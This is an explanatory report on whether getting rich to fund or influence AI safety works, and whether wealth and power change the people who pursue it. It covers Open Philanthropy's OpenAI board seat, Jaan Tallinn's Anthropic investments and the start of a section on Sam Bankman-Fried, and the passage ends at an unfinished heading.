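# Getting rich to make AI safer: what influence wealth buys, and whether money and power change the people who gain them

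## The case for getting rich to influence AI, and the case against it

Some people who worry about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) follow or recommend a strategy of making a lot of money, often by working for or investing in the companies that build AI, and then using it to shape how the technology develops. Most of them have ties to AI safety, a field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many of the field's early funders and staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. EA already called the general idea "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid career in order to donate much of the income.

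Critics worry that somebody who spends a decade becoming rich and powerful may no longer want what they wanted at the start. This change over time in what a person cares about or prioritizes is usually called value drift. (AI researchers also use the term for AI systems whose goals shift, which is a different subject.) Whether money buys influence over AI is a separate question from whether getting rich changes a person, and the answer to both could be yes.

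### The argument in premises

The case for getting rich runs roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI may be decisive for humanity's future, and the choices that settle how it goes may come soon.
2. Work on making AI safe needs money, and more than it now gets.
3. The companies that build AI create very large fortunes for their founders, employees and early investors.
4. A person committed to safety will spend such a fortune better than whoever would otherwise hold it.

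So a committed person with a chance at one of these fortunes should take it.

The claim that safety work needs more money rests on how little is spent on safety compared with AI. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of a nonprofit funding platform, estimates that spending on AI is between 100 and 1,000 times spending on safety, with hundreds of billions of dollars a year going to AI and hundreds of millions to safety. It puts nonprofit spending on climate change at about $10 billion a year. These figures are reliable only as orders of magnitude, and they come from someone whose organisation moves money to safety projects. They also don't show whether more money would help. *How to turn money into AI safety?* discusses the suspicion that donors already have money they would happily spend but can't, because talent, training, vetting or research groups are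 in short supply. If so, another $10 million would do less than the spending ratio suggests.

The fortunes are real but slow to turn into cash. AI companies pay much of their compensation in equity (shares or similar rights), which vests once an employee has worked there long enough to keep it. Because a private company's shares do not trade on an exchange, an employee can be worth millions on paper but have little to donate until the company arranges a tender offer, a sale in which staff may sell some of their shares.

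The case for getting rich depends mostly on the claim that a committed person will spend the money better than whoever would otherwise have had it. If an engineer turns down a job at an AI company, somebody else takes the job and the shares. If a worried investor refuses to buy in, other investors may well provide the money instead. Money that others would have supplied had a given investor or donor stayed away is called replacement capital. Where it is plentiful, a worried investor who buys in does little to speed up the company and still collects a profit to give away. But she also has less influence over how the company behaves, because founders who can raise money anywhere have less reason to listen to her. The claim is also a prediction about how a person will act once rich, usually made by the person who hopes to get rich.

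### From money to influence

The simplest way to influence AI with money is to give grants for research, training or policy work, which donors can do without an AI company's permission. A donor who has not yet chosen a recipient can give to a donor-advised fund (DAF), a charitable account. The gift is irrevocable, but the donor still advises where and when the account pays out.

Owning part of an AI company can give an investor influence from inside it. Shares can carry votes, and a large enough investment can come with a seat on the board, which typically appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Small shareholders get the financial return but little control. Donors can also spend on elections, by backing candidates or paying for advertising that helps or hurts them, in the hope of laws that bind every developer, including those in which the donors own nothing. But AI companies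 and their investors can spend on elections too, and they have more money to do it with.

Founding a company gives the most direct control, but it also entangles the founder most in the industry. A founder decides whom to hire, how much computing power goes to safety research, when to release a product and what legal form the company takes. One option is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit with a stated public purpose. That requirement leaves directors a lot of room, however, and a new AI company needs investors and customers like any other. It also adds another competitor to the race that worried its founder.

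A more speculative claim is that capital (data centres, factories and software, as well as the money that pays for them) will matter more after AI reaches human level than it does now, which would make all these routes more important. Today it is hard to buy results with money. A billionaire who wants a scientific breakthrough cannot easily identify the few people able to make it, and the best of them often care more about their own project than about a salary. If AI systems could do nearly all paid work, those obstacles would shrink, because anyone with enough hardware could run many copies of the best artificial researcher. Ordinary people would lose the bargaining power that their labour gives them, and whoever held capital at that moment might keep the advantage for good.

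The claim doesn't by itself mean that someone worried about AI should save money until human-level AI arrives. If the important decisions come before then, money saved until afterwards can't affect them. Savings also keep their value only if property rights survive the transition, which nobody can guarantee. The claim is also at least as good a reason to worry about concentrated power, because governments that no longer depend on people's work have less reason to look after them.

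### Why power might spoil the plan

The most famous line against the strategy is Lord Acton's "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." Acton, a Catholic historian, wrote it to Mandell Creighton, a Church of England clergyman whose two volumes on the papacy he had reviewed. In the letter, dated 5 April 1887 and included in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, Acton objected that Creighton had described the later medieval papacy as tolerant, when those popes had set up a system of persecution. Creighton also wanted historians to judge popes and kings with a presumption in their favour. Acton wanted a presumption against them that grew with their power, because power tends to corrupt and because historians have to judge people whom the courts never reached.

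The next sentence is less well known and more relevant to donors. Acton writes that great men are almost always bad, "even when they exercise influence and not authority", and influence is what a rich person buys. But the letter is weak evidence that power corrupts. Acton lists rulers who ordered or paid for killings, without comparing them with what they were like before they ruled or with people who never ruled anyone. His examples therefore can't show whether power made these rulers bad or whether they were already bad when they gained it.

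Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about advanced AI, proposed an evolutionary explanation for how power could corrupt well-meaning people. Suppose that in ancestral tribes, men who overthrew the chief and took his privileges left more descendants. Rebels who sincerely believed the old chief was corrupt would have won more followers than those who were pretending, because people are imperfect liars. Evolution could then have produced people who honestly mean well while seeking power and have no plan to abuse it, but who enjoy its privileges once they have it and feel they deserve them.

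In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that humans run on "corrupted hardware", so the feeling that it would be righteous and altruistic to take power is weak evidence that it would be. He therefore proposes the rule "do not cheat to seize power even for the good of the tribe". He still thinks that consequences are what matter in the end, but argues that people have such a bad record of judging case by case whether the end justifies the means that a flat ban leads to better consequences.

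The evolutionary story is hard to test. The trait would have had to evolve in hunter-gatherer bands, which seem to have been fairly good at keeping any one man from rising far above the rest. The rule also forbids cheating, and an employee whose shares go up has not cheated anyone. But people who get rich lawfully still have a reason to trust their own conviction less, because "I would spend it better than they would" is the kind of thought that Yudkowsky tells people to distrust.

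Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time but wrote in a personal capacity, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to take actions that significantly increase its power, whatever the motives behind them. His criticism therefore applies even if nobody becomes corrupt. His first example is raising a lot of money. He thought the community did this more than most advocacy groups do, partly because its members reason from desired outcomes back to the means, partly because they feel an unusual urgency, and partly because they concentrate on elites. Outsiders cannot check motives, so they react to the shift in power. The reactions he cited include attacks on billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial press coverage, and an organised movement for faster AI development built around open-source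 models. He expected the fights to get harder as more people who are very good at winning them came to see control of AI as worth having.

Ngo granted that nobody gets anything done without seeking some power. He advised people to put more weight on legitimacy, for instance by informing the public or designing checks on concentrated power, and on the general competence of decision-makers, even those not yet worried about AI. Above all, he wanted people to stop thinking it is their job to *ensure* that things go well, because it pushes them toward controlling others.

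Some readers rejected the comparison with other movements as an impression without data, and thought it strange coming from an employee of a company that seeks far more power than any advocacy group. Others doubted that seeking power had caused the backlash. They argued that environmentalists met a backlash because they imposed costs on polluters, and that people who want to regulate AI would presumably meet one too, however modestly they went about it. One reader, contrary to Ngo, suggested getting better at winning power struggles, but admitted that this would be uncooperative. The doubt about causes seems most damaging to versions of the criticism that treat every setback for safety advocates as proof that they sought too much power. It doesn't refute the narrower point that outsiders can't see a donor's good intentions.

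The plan can also fail even if the rich person stays committed to it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argues in *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* (2026) that people who gather money and followers for a good cause often build something that others then capture. One of his examples is a billionaire who plans to hire people to run a foundation according to his goals. Habryka fears that the AI safety movement has already gathered more than it can protect. He estimates that over half of the field's talent works at the leading AI companies, which he thinks makes the field's sense of how hard the problem is depend a good deal on those companies' incentives. A reader answered that loosely organised groups are usually easier to divide and co-opt than coordinated ones. Habryka partly agreed, saying he would feel better about the movement if it had formal membership and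 something like courts.

### Four explanations for a broken promise

An employee might join an AI company saying that she will give away half of what she earns and speak up if the company becomes reckless. Eight years later she is rich, has given little and has said nothing. At least four different things could have happened, so an observer who concludes that money corrupted her may be wrong.

Her values may have changed so that she now cares more about her family's comfort or her standing than about AI risk, which is value drift in the strict sense. A second possibility is motivated reasoning, which means coming to believe what suits one's interests while one's stated values stay the same. She may care about AI risk as much as ever but have conveniently come to believe that her company is the careful one and that her shares will do more good later. A third is selection, in which those who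 become rich or powerful were less committed from the start, so nobody changed. A fourth is constraint, in which pressure from investors, competitors or law changes what a person does but not what they want. She might, for example, have signed an agreement not to criticise the company.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed values | Private statements and costly choices shift together, and stay shifted after she leaves and sells her shares | Her old conduct returns once the money or the job is gone |
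| Motivated reasoning | Her aims stay put while her factual beliefs move toward what pays, most of all among colleagues with most at stake | Well-informed people with nothing at stake reach the same beliefs |
| Selection | Records from before the money already show weak commitment | She made real sacrifices for the cause early on |
| Constraint | She dissents in private, and her conduct follows the pressure when it rises and when it lifts | She had room to act differently and left it unused |

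Public statements are weak evidence here, because a person in any of the four situations may say the same things. Private letters, sworn testimony, choices that required a sacrifice, and comparisons with similar people who never got rich are better evidence. Psychologists have also given people power in laboratory experiments, which at least avoids the problem that those who rise to power may have been different to begin with. More than one explanation can also apply to the same person. For example, a founder who blames pressure from investors may have chosen those investors.

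Ajeya Cotra argues in *Does power corrupt?* that a good person should avoid power if it corrupts, but should seek it if corrupt people merely tend to gain it, to make up for them. She suspects the second pattern is more robust. She also names ordinary ways to go wrong, such as being swayed by flattery from people who want something, or getting used to a lifestyle that is hard to give up.

A reader's reply to her essay argues that selection still gives people reason to doubt themselves, because they do not fully know their own character. Someone might think there is a 10% chance that they would use power badly. If the bad version of them is also much more likely to gain power, the reader suggests, the chance that they are bad *given that they gained it* could be 30 to 50%. That would require the bad version to be roughly four to nine times as likely to succeed as the good one. Nobody knows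 the true ratio, but the calculation shows how someone could reasonably trust themselves today and still have good reason to doubt themselves if they gained power, even if their character never changed.

### A simple model of waiting

Some of the dispute fits into one line of arithmetic:

*money that reaches safety = wealth × share intended × (1 − annual drop-out rate)^years − harm done in earning it*

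The annual drop-out rate is the share of committed people who abandon their commitment in a year. We treat this rate as one person's chance of giving up each year.

A hypothetical employee has $10 million, intends to give half of it to safety, and waits eight years before giving. The figures here leave out harm and investment growth. If nobody dropped out, the expected donation would be $5 million. At a drop-out rate of 5% a year, the chance of still being committed after eight years is 0.95^8, or about 66%, and the expected donation falls to about $3.3 million. At 15% a year, the chance is about 27% and the expected donation about $1.4 million. Both rates are illustrative; real ones have to come from records of people who made pledges.

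Waiting to give can still be worthwhile if the assets grow fast enough to offset the risk that the donor drops out. Each year of waiting multiplies the assets by (1 + growth rate) and the chance of keeping the promise by (1 − drop-out rate), so waiting increases the expected donation only when the product of the two is more than 1. At a 5% drop-out rate, the assets must grow by more than about 5.3% a year, which an ordinary portfolio might manage. At 15%, they must grow by more than about 17.6% a year (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.176). If a dollar given now does as much good as $1.10 given next year, for example because early research shapes later work, the growth required at a 15% drop-out rate rises to about 29%. Shares in a successful AI company might grow that fast for a while, but the donor's whole plan would then depend on that company doing well, which is a strong incentive to judge it favorably.

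The formula assumes that the risk of dropping out is the same every year. Suppose that 15% of a group drop out in the first year. One year of data can't show whether everyone faces a 15% risk each year, or whether 15% were never serious and the rest will never waver. In the first case, the expected sum is still $1.4 million. In the second, 85% are still committed after eight years and the expected sum is $4.25 million.

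Harm is the hardest term to estimate. To subtract it, one has to express it in the same unit, as the amount of safety spending it would take to undo whatever the person did to speed up dangerous AI. Cotra thinks that people can more or less offset harm from work that is legal and socially accepted, including a job at an AI company, by doing something more beneficial later. Many others in her circle would rather treat AI research as a serious breach of norms. Offsetting also carries a risk because the harm comes first, so the drop-out rate reduces only the good done later. If our employee's work did $2 million worth of damage, the expected balance after eight years is still about $1.3 million with a drop-out rate of 5% a year, but about -$0.6 million with a rate of 15%.

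## Paying for a voice inside AI companies: Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn

Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn both tried to influence AI from inside the companies that build it. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It made a grant and got a board seat. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who got rich from Skype, bought shares. Both said they wanted a say more than a profit, and both had worried about AI before they paid, so their money should have been especially likely to buy influence.

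### A grant that came with a board seat

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving OpenAI, then a young nonprofit, $10 million a year for three years. As part of the deal, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit the office about once a week and expected to push for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), close analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

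Open Philanthropy said openly that it was paying mainly for the relationship, though it also thought OpenAI would probably use the money well. It believed that AI that transforms the world might arrive within 20 years, and that if it did, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organisations that only worked on reducing risk. It also thought nobody could plan well for events ten or more years away, so it preferred to be close to a leading company, where it could respond to many situations, rather than bet on one line of research. It hoped the partnership would lead to more safety work inside OpenAI and make such work more respectable elsewhere.

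Open Philanthropy predicted OpenAI's importance very well. ChatGPT came out less than six years later and set off an industry-wide race that is still going on. But Open Philanthropy also needed to be right that a friendly director could change what such a company did, and it had much less evidence for that. It wrote that OpenAI's leaders appeared "highly value-aligned" with it, although it had disagreed with their early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible.

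The people behind that judgement were unusually close. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI staff also reviewed the public explanation of the grant before it appeared. Some of the people best placed to tell Open Philanthropy whether OpenAI took safety seriously therefore worked for OpenAI. Disclosing these ties lets readers discount the judgement, but it doesn't make the judgement more independent.

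### What OpenAI got in return

Some observers called the seat cheap, because $30 million was only about 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Ben Hoffman (2017) argued that the low price should worry people. If OpenAI didn't need the money, he reasoned, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He expected that a year later, somebody deciding where to work or donate would see OpenAI among the grantees of the movement's default funder, hear no criticism from the other grantees, and take this for a consensus.

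Readers objected that OpenAI had pledges rather than cash, so $30 million might have mattered a good deal to it. Hoffman replied that if the grant let OpenAI grow significantly, Open Philanthropy was expanding an organisation that he believed made AI more dangerous, and if it didn't, what OpenAI really gained was the endorsement. One reader pointed out that if OpenAI makes AI more dangerous, the grant was a mistake whatever its size, and the argument about endorsement adds nothing. Another couldn't think of anyone who had started trusting OpenAI because of Open Philanthropy.

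The second objection looks weaker in hindsight, because many people from effective altruism did go to work at OpenAI. In a later discussion on the movement's forum, one defender of the grant guessed that these people had sped up the arrival of advanced AI by six months to three years, far more than the $30 million had. He still thought the grant was good overall, and he didn't think it was the reason most of them went. He gave no method for his estimate, but if it is even roughly right, the grant's effect on people's careers matters much more than its effect on OpenAI's budget.

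Critics and defenders also disagreed about how much the money could have sped up frontier research. One critic compared such research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs, say, $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. If OpenAI had no other money, the $30 million grant would pay for 30 draws and give it a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough (1 − 0.99^30). If OpenAI could already pay for 300 draws, the extra 30 would raise its chance only from about 95% to about 96%. OpenAI seems to have had plenty of other money, in which case the grant did little harm of this kind.

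Someone on the funder's side, who had reviewed the 2016 correspondence and talked to Karnofsky, saw essentially no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so become a for-profit company sooner. If he is right, the grant may even have delayed that change a little. He was an interested party, but his claim that OpenAI would have survived without the grant is easy to believe, because OpenAI had announced its large pledges well before Open Philanthropy got involved.

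### What Karnofsky did with the seat

Karnofsky sat on the board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025), about a year beyond the grant's three-year term. There is little public record of what he did there. The same person on the funder's side wrote that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but named no decision that Karnofsky had changed. He added that it is hard to establish what difference any one director makes, and that there might be legal limits on what he could share.

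In 2017, Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had "resulted in concrete differences" in what OpenAI did. Karnofsky came close to answering in a 2023 interview. He agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, but he rejected the idea that OpenAI was a negative force and called the question highly debatable. He said OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in these risks than whichever company would have taken its place. He also thought taking part in its early decisions had brought benefits, but he didn't say which decisions.

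In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of its computing power on alignment over four years. The promise is poor evidence that Karnofsky's seat had a lasting effect, though defenders of the grant thought it more concrete than their earlier evidence. A sceptic noticed that it covered 20% of what the company had in 2023. If computing power for training AI kept growing about 4.2-fold a year, as it had been, OpenAI would have roughly 311 times as much by 2027, and the promised amount would be about 0.06% of it. Ten months after the promise, Jan Leike, who led the alignment work with one of OpenAI's founders, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman admitted that the company had more to do. Karnofsky isn't to blame for any of this, since he had left two years before the promise.

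### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Open Philanthropy no longer had a seat on the board, although Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, had once worked for Open Philanthropy. The episode is still the best evidence of how much influence a board seat gives, because the directors used their strongest power.

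On paper, that power was unusually strong. A nonprofit controlled the business, and its directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. TIME reported that Altman had helped design this arrangement to protect the company from the wrong incentives. The directors could dismiss him without consulting investors, and they did, saying he had lost their confidence. Five days later he had his job back, and Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director who had voted against him, were leaving the board.

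The pressure on the board came from investors and employees, not from a court or a vote. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. Venture capitalists pressed for his return. Most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors brought him back and resigned. Those employees owned equity in a company worth more than $80 billion, and the dismissal put in doubt both that valuation and a pending tender offer through which they could sell some of their equity.

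The directors had the right to choose who ran OpenAI, but they couldn't pay for its computing power themselves or make its researchers stay. If the staff had left for Microsoft, they would have built the same systems there, where no nonprofit board could dismiss anyone, and the board would have been left with OpenAI's name and some contracts. For a director worried about safety, that may have been worse than having Altman back. The board could destroy the company but couldn't control what it did, and everyone involved could see that the directors didn't want to destroy it.

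The pending sale doesn't prove that employees signed for the money. Some were loyal to Altman, and the directors' public explanation was so vague that even an employee with no shares might have signed. But nearly everyone with money in the company had a reason to want him back, and nobody stood to get rich by supporting the board. Microsoft's first investment, $1 billion in 2019, was more than thirty times Open Philanthropy's whole grant. A funder who takes a board seat early should expect later investors to bring far more money, along with employees whose savings depend on it.

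The day after the dismissal, one person on the effective altruism forum was already worried that Altman would either start a new company that cared less about safety, or return and remove the directors who cared about it most. Toner and McCauley later wrote in *The Economist* that companies' attempts to regulate themselves become unenforceable under pressure from enormous profits, and that governments have to intervene. A better-designed board might have lasted longer, or at least explained itself better. Anthropic has tried a different design, which this report covers along with the company's founders.

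### Displacing money that doesn't care

Tallinn started worrying about AI after he read Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays and talked to him for four hours in March 2009. He then put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, some of them AI companies. He wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", as he put it in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). A startup sells a limited number of shares in each round, so his purchases left fewer for indifferent investors.

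Jaan Tallinn first tried paying for a voice at DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. He sat on its board. By his own account, he skipped the first funding round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. With a stake that size, he could give advice but couldn't decide who bought the laboratory.

Tallinn had a much bigger role with Anthropic. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start the company, partly because they thought OpenAI wasn't focused enough on safety. Tallinn got in touch as soon as he heard, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), an article in the Estonian business daily Äripäev, puts the company's valuation in that round at $623 million. PitchBook, a data company, puts it at about $461 million, according to NDTV Profit's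 *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. People familiar with the investment told CNBC that Tallinn hadn't expected to make a profit on it.

He had mixed feelings about it even then. He told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation", because one more competitor might speed everyone up. He also turned down a board seat and argued for giving it to Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher at Open Philanthropy whom he trusted to represent his concerns.

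By April 2023, Tallinn thought the strategy had failed. The Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded to reduce large-scale risks, had just published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their most powerful experiments for six months. Neither Anthropic nor the other laboratories he had funded signed it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company never signs petitions. Tallinn complained that people in the industry were worried in private but avoided public steps to deal with the problem. He still considered Anthropic by far the most safety-conscious laboratory he had seen, but he wasn't sure that it, or anyone, should be building such systems. He wanted governments to limit the computing power that companies may use to train a model.

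Some of this disappointment concerns a letter that was never likely to stop anyone. Tallinn has since said that the institute asked for only six months partly to make it obvious that no pause would happen without governments. Anthropic's refusal to sign is also weak evidence about whether his private advice helped, and he credited the company with holding back its Claude chatbot for safety reasons. But he had hoped to steer the technology toward safety, and even as an investor he couldn't get the company to sign the letter.

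Tallinn's influence didn't grow with the value of his shares. In April 2026 he talked to the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold, soon after Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos, its most capable model at the time. Hsu asked whether he had helped bring about the delay, and Tallinn said he hadn't, at least not directly. He said that each stakeholder had "less and less voice" as the company grew, and that things now moved so fast that they were hard to follow from outside the San Francisco area. He didn't think he could make a company do something it didn't want to do.

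Tallinn had also changed his plans for influencing AI from outside. He began by supporting a few small research groups, then helped start institutes, including one at Cambridge University. He then tried to persuade legislators, but that "really hasn't gone far" with the current US administration. He now wants to build public demand for rules, so that politicians benefit from writing them. He and the two former OpenAI directors started from very different positions, but all three decided that laws were needed to achieve what insiders couldn't.

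### Would somebody else have paid?

People often ask Tallinn why he invests in something he fears. He gave his fullest answer on LessWrong in 2025, after a critic listed him among Anthropic's early backers. He wrote that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most scenarios he could imagine without his involvement, venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start. He also argued that he gives more when he is richer, and that his donations are needed most if AI progresses quickly, which is also when his shares should be worth most.

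The first of these is the replacement-capital argument. *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, an article in the Czech business magazine CzechCrunch, cites a Forbes estimate that Tallinn put about $60 million into Anthropic over two rounds. If others would have supplied 90% of that money, his decision added only $6 million to Anthropic's budget, and the other $54 million changed only who owned the shares. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and at the offering price of $83 a share, his stake was worth $15.6 billion, about 260 times what he had paid. If he gave half of it to safety work, that would be several times what Manifund thinks the whole field spends in a year.

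The same assumption makes Tallinn nearly powerless inside the company. How much an investor can ask for depends roughly on how much time, money or trouble it would take the founders to replace him, and Tallinn thinks that Anthropic could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation. If his voice in the company depends on his money, the money can't have bought him a strong voice while making no difference to the company.

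However, Tallinn also suspects that the founders didn't want venture capitalists' profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. If so, he was offering something hard to find elsewhere and could have asked for more in return. But his only threat was to walk away, which would have left Anthropic to the investors he wanted to displace. OpenAI's directors had the same problem in 2023, and people who care about what happens to a company will often have it when they bargain with people who care less.

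Tallinn's endorsement is harder to replace than his money. He found it plausible, though unclear, that having investors known for their concern about safety helped Anthropic recruit its first employees. Hoffman's complaint about OpenAI applies here too. Even if a venture capitalist had supplied the money instead, that would not have reassured a worried engineer that the company was safe to join. Before investing, Tallinn talked to Yudkowsky and another prominent critic of AI development, and he admits that the risk of seeming to approve made him hesitate. Wei Dai, a long-time writer on AI risk, also had a chance to invest in Anthropic but turned it down. He didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans, take part in something he thought increased the danger, or let a stake bias what he thought and said about Anthropic.

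The replacement argument also works less well for a group than for one person. Tallinn and Moskovitz both joined the first round, and each could truthfully have said that the company would manage without him. But if all the worried investors reason this way, each is relying on the others to invest, so the argument has to consider what would have happened if they had all refused. Tallinn accepted this as a fair criticism. His critic thought it would have been better for the whole community to agree not to help start another such company, but granted that by 2021 Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture capitalists anyway. In that case, a joint refusal would have lost Anthropic some goodwill and perhaps some early recruits, and the refusers would have lost their access and their profit. Whether it would have slowed anything down depends mostly on those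 recruits, whom nobody has counted.

Tallinn's point about fast progress is clever, since it amounts to insurance that pays out when the danger is greatest. But shares in a private company are hard to sell, and he admitted that if AI arrives very soon, his policy "does not work too well". The stock market listing has not solved this yet because, according to CzechCrunch, Tallinn is subject to a lock-up, which stops earlier shareholders from selling for several months. The price can also fall before he can sell. Sam Bourgi reported in *Elon Musk didn’t sell a single share in SpaceX’s record $85.7B IPO* that the shares ended their first day at $97.17 but traded just below $83 by 26 November.

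Tallinn wrote in 2025 that when he tries to imagine a world in which he had declined to invest, it doesn't look obviously better, though a difference might still emerge. That seems about right for the money, but he has less of an answer for the endorsement that came with it. His critic suggested a simple remedy, which was to publish his concerns about a company before investing in it. Engineers thinking of joining would then know what to watch for, and executives would have a list of concerns to answer. Tallinn could still have bought his shares unless the founders objected, and an objection would have been useful information.

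### Whether the funders changed

Karnofsky ended up much closer to the industry than he started. He married Daniela Amodei, who worked at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic and became its president. He has disclosed a financial interest in both companies through her, and Anthropic later hired him. Open Philanthropy had already argued in 2017, when he was engaged to Amodei, that close involvement with a leading AI company was one of the best ways to reduce the risk. His priorities don't visibly change between the grant and the job, which counts against a critic's possible reading that the industry absorbed him. Motivated reasoning is harder to rule out, because his belief that safety-minded people should work closely with AI companies has suited his household the whole time. He never held that belief without those ties, so his record can't show whether they influenced it.

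Moskovitz was already a billionaire when he joined Anthropic's first funding round, reportedly on Karnofsky's advice. He has since reportedly moved his stake into a nonprofit vehicle, so that any gains go to charity. If so, he gave up a large profit, which is better evidence of steady priorities than a statement would be. Some conflict of interest remains, because a philanthropist who plans to give away the proceeds still has a reason to hope that Anthropic does well, as do the organisations that expect his grants.

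Tallinn has a longer record, and his aims look stable throughout. Two years after leading Anthropic's first round, he backed a pause that would have applied to Anthropic and could have lowered the value of his own shares. In 2025 his institute launched a statement against building superintelligence without broad support from scientists and the public. He said on the Manifold podcast that he had refused the Anthropic board seat because it would have been a conflict of interest and interfered with his work at the institute. He has changed his mind several times about what works, usually after something he tried had failed, but that is consistent with having fixed aims.

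Tallinn may still judge Anthropic more kindly than he would without the shares. Since at least 2023 he has praised it as the most careful company, and in 2026 he called the Mythos delay the first serious counterexample to his view that AI companies won't regulate themselves. When asked on the same podcast why some people dismiss the risks of AI, he first mentioned financial interest, citing Upton Sinclair's remark about how hard it is to explain something to people whose jobs depend on not understanding it. Tallinn plainly understands the risk, so money would be more likely to affect his view of whether Anthropic is making things better or worse. He has said for years that he is unsure about that. Wei Dai declined to invest so that neither he nor anyone else would have to wonder whether money had biased his judgment.

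Tallinn has also told Äripäev that he invests in AI companies simply to be there and talk to people. If access was his goal, he got it, at least in the early years. He said he was on good terms with most of the people who run the leading companies, though he hadn't spoken to Altman for about two years. Influence would mean getting those people to do something they didn't already want to do, and he doesn't claim to have done that.

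How Tallinn uses the profit will reveal more about his priorities than anything he has done so far. In 2020 he made a five-year pledge that tied his giving to the price of the cryptocurrency ether. For 2024 he owed 20,000 times the year's lowest price of $2,100, or $42 million. Tallinn (2025) reported in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that his donations had funded $51 million in grants that year, which exceeded the pledged amount and completed the pledge. He had given over $4 million more in the first quarter of 2025 and promised at least $10 million to that year's round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he makes many of his AI safety grants.

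Those sums came from a much smaller fortune than Tallinn has now. Forbes estimates his wealth at a little over $20 billion, and he declined to comment on his stake before the listing, according to *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic*, an article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita. At his 2024 rate of giving, $15.6 billion would last about 300 years. Tallinn expects the danger within years rather than decades, so his case for having invested at all requires him to give the money away far faster once he can sell.

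## Earning to give at the largest scale: Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn were already rich when they began spending money on AI. Sam Bankman-Fried set out to get rich so that he could give the money away, and his career is the largest test so far of earning to give. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, quickly became one of the biggest funders of AI safety, and bought a large stake in Anthropic. He is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud.

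### From Jane Street to FTX

Bankman-Fried's parents, both Stanford law professors, brought him up as a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by how much they add to everyone's well-being. He was studying physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he had lunch with William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. MacAskill urged him to earn to give and suggested an internship at Jane Street, a trading firm in New York.

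This account comes from *Sam Bankman-Fried Has a Savior Complex* (Fisher, 2022), an admiring profile on the website of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. According to Harper's (2023), Sequoia had invested $150 million in FTX and took the profile down two days before FTX filed for bankruptcy. The profile's praise is weak evidence, but Bankman-Fried described similar motives to Michael Lewis, who wrote a book about him. The Chronicle of Philanthropy quotes him telling Lewis that it "felt unambitious to not care about what happened to the rest of the world".

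At Jane Street, Bankman-Fried gave away half his income. His largest gifts went to two charities MacAskill had co-founded, the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. He was happy there, but by 2017 he had decided that the job was too safe. Traders at Jane Street learned to be risk-neutral, which means valuing a 50% chance of $100 the same as a certain $50. Bankman-Fried thought an altruist should choose a career the same way, because a starving child doesn't care which donor sends the food. He asked Fisher to imagine "a thousand of you" all taking big risks, with some of them succeeding.

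He founded Alameda Research that year to exploit a gap between bitcoin prices in Asia and the United States. Fisher reports that his first 15 hires all came from effective altruism, that Tallinn supplied a good part of an early $50 million loan, and that half the profits went to charities the movement approved of.

FTX followed in 2019. Bankman-Fried told 80,000 Hours in early 2022 that he had given the exchange a 20% chance of success, and that nobody else at the company had been as optimistic. But the biggest exchanges made a few billion dollars a year, so even that chance of joining them seemed worth taking. By 2022, FTX's customers were trading $10 billion to $15 billion a day, and investors had valued the company at $32 billion.

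### What he bought in AI

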